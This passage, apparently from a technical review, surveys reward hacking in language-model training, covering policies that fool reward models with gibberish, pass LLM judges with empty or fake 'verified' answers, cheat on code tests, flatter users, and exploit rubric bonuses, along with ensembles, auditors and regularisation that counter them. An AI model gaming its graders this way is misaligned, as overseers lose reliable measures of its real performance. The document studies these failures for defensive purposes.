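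They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone, but the selected answers still follow a different distribution from ordinary ones, with a KL divergence of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

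The KL divergence is 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold reward of the starting policy to zero. As $d$ increased, the gold reward rose and then fell along a simple curve for each method, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depended on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
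|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Slope | $\alpha - 2\beta d$ | $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which all gains are lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

An example with invented constants shows how differently the two curves behave. For best-of-n, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from 60,000 lowers it only to 1.16. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers, so it is hard to push best-of-n far enough to do serious damage.

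For reinforcement learning, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.79 when $d = 4.5$, a KL divergence of 20, and falls to zero at $d = 12.2$. The second distance is $e$ (about 2.7) times the first, whatever the constants. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A policy that peaks after 100 steps would therefore lose its whole gain by about step 270 and get worse from there.

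Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which makes a large difference in reinforcement learning. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak from 1.79 to 3.09. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Training four times on the same comparisons was not as good as having four times as many.

The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit at $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve is less certain because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near that point.

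Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality. When quality and noise are both normally distributed, Goodhart's law applies only in its weak form, in which quality still rises but by less than the score. If their variances are equal, half of each gain in score is a gain in quality. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must be more systematic, and the paper attributes the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

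Later papers found similar curves in other settings. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with a different family of models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the standard, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

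### When the gold standard is a model

The design measures how far a policy drifts from the gold model, which may have faults of its own. For example, the paper's appendix includes a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a rambling answer about potholes, which it scored 0.55, so the gold reward rose even though the answer got worse.

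Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence of the problem in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. In some experiments, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold standard. In others, they trained a policy to attack the same reward model, which gave high scores to long answers with nonsense in the middle. In 83% of the attack pairs that people checked, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer people thought worse.

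The curves will not show any bias that the gold model shares with people or with its proxies. They also don't cover loops in which the reward model keeps learning, because only the policy changed here.

### High scores for gibberish

A determined search could still fool reward models in 2026, although they were much larger by then and trained on better data. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They had a language model write answers, replaced every token with another using a fixed random table, and had the reward model score the resulting nonsense. They then used the scores as rewards to train the language model with GRPO.

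At first the nonsense answers scored −18 on average. By the end of training they averaged +43.8, while GPT-5's answers to the same prompts averaged +17.5. All 800 final nonsense answers scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 26 points means odds of more than 100 billion to one that the nonsense answer is better. One high-scoring answer to a request for a short story about a girl and her dog repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat".

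Random tokens scored −3.4, so the reward model doesn't simply give high scores to strange text. The high scores come from particular patterns that only optimisation finds. Length also affected the score. In a variant of the attack with a different token table, answers cut to 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, while the full 2,048-token answers averaged over +30.

An ordinary policy is unlikely to reach these patterns, because the attack used no KL penalty and the token table let a fluent model produce text it would almost never write otherwise. The experiment still shows that a top benchmark rank is weak evidence of how well a reward model holds up under optimisation. It is also an extreme case of the heavy-tailed error that makes Goodhart's law severe.

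### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules for reasoning

One response is to avoid learned rewards wherever something more reliable exists. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a reasoning model on mathematics, code and logic with rewards from fixed rules. The rules compared the final answer with a known one, ran code against tests, and checked the format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had observed that they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. With rules alone, an early version's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

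Fixed rules can't grade a poem or a piece of advice, so DeepSeek trained reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged four times each, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek dropped pairs with close scores and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers. Even with these precautions, it used learned rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

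### Limiting how far the policy moves

A step limit like DeepSeek's is a form of early stopping, and a KL penalty can have much the same effect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the penalty made training settle earlier. At any given KL, it raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

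Deciding when to stop training requires a measure other than the learned reward. In one experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, the policy performed best after only 50 steps. In the 2022 experiments, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, so training a small policy, which takes less compute, might show at what KL to stop training a larger one.

The stopping point varies between tasks, however. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tracked three kinds of reward hacking against true performance. When the policy learned to flatter users, the reward and true performance rose together for a long time before separating. When it learned to exploit visible code tests, true performance collapsed early and fell below that of the starting model. A single stopping point for a mixture of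 tasks will therefore be too late for some and too early for others.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit should depend on the amount of data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL budget, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, then in their model the gain in true reward is at most

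$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the bound. The KL budget should therefore grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units.

The team checked this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and used no human labels.

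### Ensembles and adversarial retraining

Developers can also try to improve the reward instead of restraining the policy. An *ensemble* combines several reward models trained on different samples of the data or from different random starts. A strange answer may get too high a score from one model but is less likely to get one from all of them. Developers can average the scores or, more cautiously, take the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement.

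*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found no over-optimisation in best-of-n with either cautious method, but simple averaging failed to prevent it when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. Ensembles needn't use much more compute than one reward model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, three output layers on one shared model reached about the same gold reward as three full models.

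Ensembles are limited because their members learn from similar data and can share mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on answers from an attacking policy. Disagreement is useful for spotting bizarre text, but subtracting it from every score mostly adds noise.

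One team used disagreement between two reward models to find weak points in one of them, then trained against those weak points. The team rewarded an attacking policy for producing answers that the target model rated above average and the second model rated very low. It added about a thousand of these answers to the comparison data as losers, each paired with an ordinary answer as the winner, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

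Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. The best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later and more gradually. The procedure took 672 GPU hours instead of 224, and it can't find an error that both reward models share. Adding many more than a thousand attack examples made results worse.

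### Auditing the reward

Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and add an *auditor*, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. They first train it against a "hacker" policy, which tries to get high rewards without detection. They then freeze the auditor and train the real policy on the adjusted reward

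$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r \times A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ controls the severity. On a set of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine ones 0.91 on average and exploits 0.89, so its scores could barely tell them apart. The auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with the typical genuine value keeps 79% of its reward and one with the typical exploit value keeps 4%.

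The team compared this with other controls on three models. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include how often the model gave in to a user who wrongly disagreed (sycophancy) and how often it cheated on code tests. All results are percentages except the helpfulness score.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
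| No control | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Ensemble average | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adversarial retraining | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retraining on the hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditing | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The KL penalty reduced both the hacking and the gains, as early stopping would. Adversarial retraining did better than the penalty on every measure, and auditing did best on all of them. The table row above auditing suggests that the attack examples alone explain only part of its lead. Even so, the audited model cheated on code nearly five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

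This comparison favoured auditing in some ways. Its inventors ran the tests, and the ensemble used plain averaging, the weakest of the methods from 2023. The auditor also learned from good answers that the team had validated against task-specific measures of true quality, which gave it a partial external check. Training transferred well between detecting sycophancy and detecting padded answers, but an auditor trained on either did only a little better than chance at detecting cheating on code.

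The method also needs access to the reward model's internals. Because the auditor is frozen while the policy trains, the policy could learn to fool it too. Beigi and colleagues argue that the auditor has already faced a hacker policy trained specifically to evade it, a harder opponent than ordinary training would produce. Their argument holds only if the hacker found most of the weak points, which a longer run against the adjusted reward could test.

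## Training against a language-model judge

A judge's prompt can include the correct answer for comparison. Fixed rules can also compare answers, but they may reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that over 99% of the answers that passed any of three common rule-based checkers were correct. On one hard set of mathematics problems, though, the rules accepted only 78% of correct answers. A language model handles differences in notation better, but it makes errors that a policy can learn to exploit. In the experiments below, the judge stays frozen and only the policy changes.

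### Empty answers that pass

A collapsed training run led Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) to the problem they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked these phrases as correct even though its prompt included the correct answer.

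The team then tested a range of judges with ten empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Qwen2.5-72B nevertheless scored 94% on VerifyBench, a standard test of judges, so a good score on such a test does little to ensure that a judge will reject empty answers.

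Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted empty answers less often than those with 32 and 72 billion, so larger judges were not reliably safer. Having the judge reason in writing and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 13% to 40%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared two answers, cut the larger model's rate on school arithmetic from 88% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the same change lowered it only from 62% to 50%.

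### Exposure

You can't tell from a list of a judge's flaws which ones a policy will exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, one judge accepted many empty or deceptive answers in tests, but the policy trained against it never exploited those flaws. A policy trained against a more accurate judge, fine-tuned from the first, did exploit it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. A flaw can affect training only when the policy writes an answer that uses it and the judge accepts that answer. They call the expected number of such answers per training step the flaw's *exposure*:

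$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per step, $p$ is the share of them that use the flaw, and $a$ is the share of those that the judge accepts.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. In 2% of them, it claims that its "advanced algorithms" have confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts 61% of these claims. In another 1%, it announces that the answer is correct and that certain theorems prove it, and the judge accepts 90% of these. The exposures are

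$$256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 \approx 3.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 256 \times 0.01 \times 0.90 \approx 2.3$$

The policy earns more rewards from the algorithms than from the theorems, so it should learn the algorithm trick first, even though a test of the judge alone would suggest that the theorems are the greater danger.

### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues tested this on a small policy model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using math problems with whole-number answers. They chose 14 patterns of deceptive or empty answers, including lone symbols, gibberish, fake system messages and "Thought process:". They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern on 471 problems.

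The policy produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the team planted them. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each share once. This rotation changed how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it. Otherwise, the two rates might have moved together, making their effects hard to separate.

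The main experiment consisted of 36 runs of 300 steps each, 33 with planted patterns and three without. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. A rule-based checker tracked whether answers were correct but had no influence on training. The team counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that used it and passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

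The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the judge's most accepted pattern in only six and the policy's most frequent in only two. In five runs, it was neither.

The team also ran six tests with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. In each test, exposure predicted one pattern while either acceptance or frequency alone predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct all six times. The worked example above is a rounded version of one of these pairs. In the real runs, the policy produced the theorem pattern only 0.4% to 0.6% of the time, so the gap in exposure was wider than in the example.

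Acceptance rate alone still predicts fairly well whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in about 97% of comparisons, and a higher acceptance rate in about 94%. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict exploitation. The fine-tuned judge from *From Accuracy to Robustness* was 98% accurate, and policies exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems. The judge it was fine-tuned from was 93% accurate, and policies exploited it in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

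Exposure also roughly predicted the step at which exploitation began, which was about 280 divided by the exposure. In the example, that would be around step 90 for the algorithm pattern and step 120 for the theorem pattern. In the six two-pattern runs, exploitation began earlier, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

The prediction covers only the first pattern to win. In three of the four two-pattern runs where that pattern had the lower acceptance rate, the other later overtook it. At the start, most answers in each GRPO group fail, so both patterns gain. Once the algorithm pattern fills the group, about 61% of answers pass, and a new pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it more often than that. The theorem pattern, accepted 90% of the time, can spread as long as the policy still produces it. In one run with this pair, the policy began to exploit the theorem pattern 20 steps after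 the algorithm pattern and had switched to it by the end of training. In the other run, the theorem pattern had already disappeared from the policy's answers.

### Why exploitation happened only on hard problems

The team trained on a set of hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and a set of easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred only in runs with planted patterns on hard problems, in 12 of 21. None of the 12 runs on easy problems had any, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

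GRPO's advantage formula suggests why. Suppose a share $q$ of a group of eight answers passes, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The mean reward is $q$ and the standard deviation, in the version that divides by seven instead of eight, is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted answer therefore has an advantage of

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If a trick produces the only accepted answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is 2.5. If six of the eight are accepted, each accepted answer's advantage is only 0.54. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted answer that uses the trick has an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one.

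Failed tricks also affect training because they receive negative advantages. If the judge accepts a trick with probability $a$, the trick's average advantage is roughly $(a - q)$ divided by the same standard deviation. For the pattern with 61% acceptance, this is about +0.96 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones. On easy problems, the policy earns slightly more reward by trying to solve them, so training gradually discourages the trick.

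The two sets also drew on different sources of problems, so difficulty may not be the only cause. If it is the main cause, cheating is rewarded most strongly on problems that the policy rarely solves, but developers can't simply switch to easy ones, because under GRPO the policy learns nothing from problems it always solves.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

In the three runs without planted patterns, the policy did not exploit the judge. At the policy's natural rates, every pattern's exposure would have stayed below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted everything, whereas every pattern exploited in the main runs had an exposure of at least 1.92. The experiment therefore explains which loophole a policy exploits once it produces several, but not how it comes to produce them. It also covers only one small policy, short runs, one kind of problem and 14 known patterns, and a larger policy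 might produce others.

Other evidence suggests that loopholes do appear outside such experiments. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues noticed was an accident. Fine-tuning data can also introduce a flaw that nobody intended. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which six models learned from worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

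Newer judges have fewer weaknesses, but a single one may be enough for a policy to exploit. Lyu and colleagues tested two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also rejected nearly all of them, but it accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems, and policies went on to exploit this.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) independently support the idea behind exposure. They changed an exact checker for decimal arithmetic to accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy added it to working that was mostly sound, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% for the unaltered checker. The outcome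 depended on how often the policy used the word at the start and how much reward the word brought. The checker's overall error rate at the start did not predict the outcome, and accuracy could collapse totally even when that rate was very low.

Random errors are much less harmful. If a checker randomly accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $g$ of right ones, the average reward is $1-g$ for a right answer and $f$ for a wrong one, a difference of $1-f-g$. With 20% errors of each kind, this difference is still 60% of what it would be with an error-free checker, and the errors have no pattern that the policy could learn to exploit.

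### Rubric rewards

Many tasks, such as giving health advice, have no single correct answer to put in the judge's prompt. For these tasks, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge built with a known bias. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored answers against a rubric. A second copy checked each answer for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The team recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so it could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus instead of doing the task well.

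The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with one bias at a time. It exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The table compares these starting steps with an *odds ratio* from the first 60 steps of training. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

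| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. Training for quality then makes the feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Self-praise appeared mostly in weaker answers, so training for quality worked against the bonus. The team suspects that in the two settings without hacking, the feature was too rare for the policy to find in time. Low exposure would have the same effect.

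The hacking damaged real performance. On HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the rubric alone. After training with the bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1.

The team also built a language-model agent to find when hacking began, using training logs but not the separate scores. In five of the six runs, its estimate was within 16 steps of the start. In the sixth, where the fixed format spread slowly, it was 82 steps late. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three runs, perhaps because a flattering phrase looks harmless unless the monitor can tell that it has spread to every answer.

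### Patching the judge or replacing it

No experiment has compared all the main controls under the same conditions. The simplest control is to mask a known flaw. Lyu and colleagues tried this by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they masked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had originally exploited a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, they masked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and it found another only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

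Retraining the judge can close a class of loopholes. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on the mixture. It accepted 0.1% of the ten empty answers and agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. They didn't use this judge to train a policy, but Gupta and Joshi describe a similar repair that prevented all eight of the training collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

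A stronger judge helps if it is hard to fool, which is not the same as being large. The smallest judge that Lyu and colleagues tested, xVerify-0.5B-I, did not accept any single pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and checked them with three leading models. They counted a criterion as wrongly marked only if all three models rejected it. On medical questions, the share wrongly marked as met rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part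 criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

The strong judge couldn't fix flaws in the rubric. The three leading models preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded the absence of errors and other faults. A policy that adds facts, some of them false, scores well under such a rubric even if the judge applies it perfectly. The three models may share blind spots, but they used the same standard for both sets of answers, so a general preference for the untrained model can't explain the reversal.

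*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a simple change to the reward, which is to leave out about 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria during training. Every answer in a GRPO group is scored on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. This reduced reward hacking in policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters without lowering performance on the training task. It probably works by making each criterion a less dependable source of reward, but it can't add criteria missing from the original rubric.

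### KL penalties and gradient regularisation

Developers can also change how the policy learns instead of changing the judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saw the correct answer and scored each attempt from 1 to 5. When nothing constrained the policy's training, the judge's scores rose steeply while the policy's true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to fill its answers with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

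The team compared a KL penalty with *gradient regularisation*. The gradient shows how to change the weights to raise the reward fastest, and its size shows how steeply the reward would rise. Gradient regularisation penalises that steepness, so training maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where $\nabla J$ is the gradient of the average reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

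The method assumes that true quality varies smoothly. If the judge gives a 1 and a 5 to two answers that differ only in a few brackets, at least one score must be badly wrong, because the answers are nearly equal in quality. Exploits of this kind form narrow peaks in the reward, and the penalty steers the policy towards flatter regions, where the scores are more likely to be right. To calculate the penalty, the program computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again on the same answers, and divides the difference by the size of the move. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds the policy took to write its answers.

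The table gives accuracy on new problems, in percent, for two sizes of policy.

| Reward and control | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge, no control | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Fixed rules, no control | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Fixed rules, KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 |
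| Fixed rules, gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Training against the judge without a control nearly destroyed the larger policy's ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty prevented this, but with fixed rules it lowered the smaller policy's score by eight points. Gradient regularisation did better than the penalty in every column. Even so, fixed rules with no control beat the best result with a judge, so a developer who can check answers exactly has little reason to use a small judge.

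A KL penalty can also be too weak to matter. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a model to predict the next line of a conversation, with a KL coefficient $\beta$ of only 0.001. A judge compared the model's reply with the real one for meaning and completeness. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model assigned lower and lower probability to what people had said. Its replies became wordy and full of needless affirmation. When people chose between model replies and real ones, the untrained model won 36.5% of the time and the judge-trained versions never won. Letting the model reason before replying raised its judge scores further but made its predictions of human replies much worse. Fine-tuning directly on the human replies, with no judge, raised the win rate to 47%.

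Gradient regularisation does not address cases where the judge overrates a broad class of answers, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. The reward then has no narrow peak to avoid, and the penalty might even favour the flawed region. A rubric that rewards every added fact could produce this error, because longer answers would almost always score higher. The team's experiments with judges covered only mathematics. A stray bracket in a mathematical answer is easier to recognise as an exploit than a long, slightly inaccurate answer about medicine.

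## Training the judge together with the model it grades

A policy can learn to exploit a frozen judge's flaws, and a frozen judge stops helping once it can't tell the policy's good answers from its better ones. Updating the judge during training could solve both problems, but then the grading standard changes along with the answers. In the simplest case, the judge and the policy are the same model, so every update changes both.

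### A model that grades its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work with Llama 2 70B. The team first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five. The team paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). This method makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other without a separate reward model. The updated model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

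| | Human examples only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when grading | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School arithmetic problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge as well as a better writer, at least on these tests. But most of its grading skill came from people, whose grading examples had already raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Self-training added only three points. People had written the answers in that test, so it doesn't show how well the model graded its own increasingly long answers.

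Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that judges' bias towards long answers may have inflated the win rate. When they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, the later versions again did better against a baseline. The model got slightly worse at school arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong. Two rounds are too few to show whether the writer and the judge would eventually drift together. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that later systems also had the model judge its own judgments, and that self-rewarding methods still performed poorly in mathematics.

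### Rewarding agreement

A model can also grade itself without a grading prompt. With a *self-consistency reward*, it answers the same question several times, and each answer earns a reward for matching the others. Suppose 12 of 16 answers make the same mistake, one is correct, and the other three are all different. If the reward is the fraction of the 16 answers that match, counting the answer itself, each of the 12 earns 0.75 and the correct answer earns 0.0625.

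A stricter version, majority voting, gives a reward of 1 to each of the 12 and 0 to the rest. GRPO rescales the rewards, so the two versions have the same effect here. Each mistaken answer gets an advantage of 0.58, and the correct one gets −1.73. Training then makes the mistake more common, which makes the next vote more lopsided.

The method can still work well if the most common answer is usually right. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 answers per problem. With two sets of mathematics problems, this training raised scores on separate tests about as much as training on the correct answers did. With a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. As it fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. The collapsed model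 wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earned the full reward because every answer matched the majority.

A model's reasoning can remain sound even when its final answers collapse. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a physics problem. It received the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

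### When agreement fails as a reward

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why the outcome depends so heavily on where the model starts. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. If training fully optimises the majority-vote reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

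If $\beta = 1$ and each round uses the latest model as its reference, an answer that starts at 60% goes to 80%, then 92%, then 97%, whether or not it is right. A real update moves only part of the way, but in the same direction.

The team saw this when it trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. It switched from a wrong answer to the right one on two problems, and from right to wrong on one.

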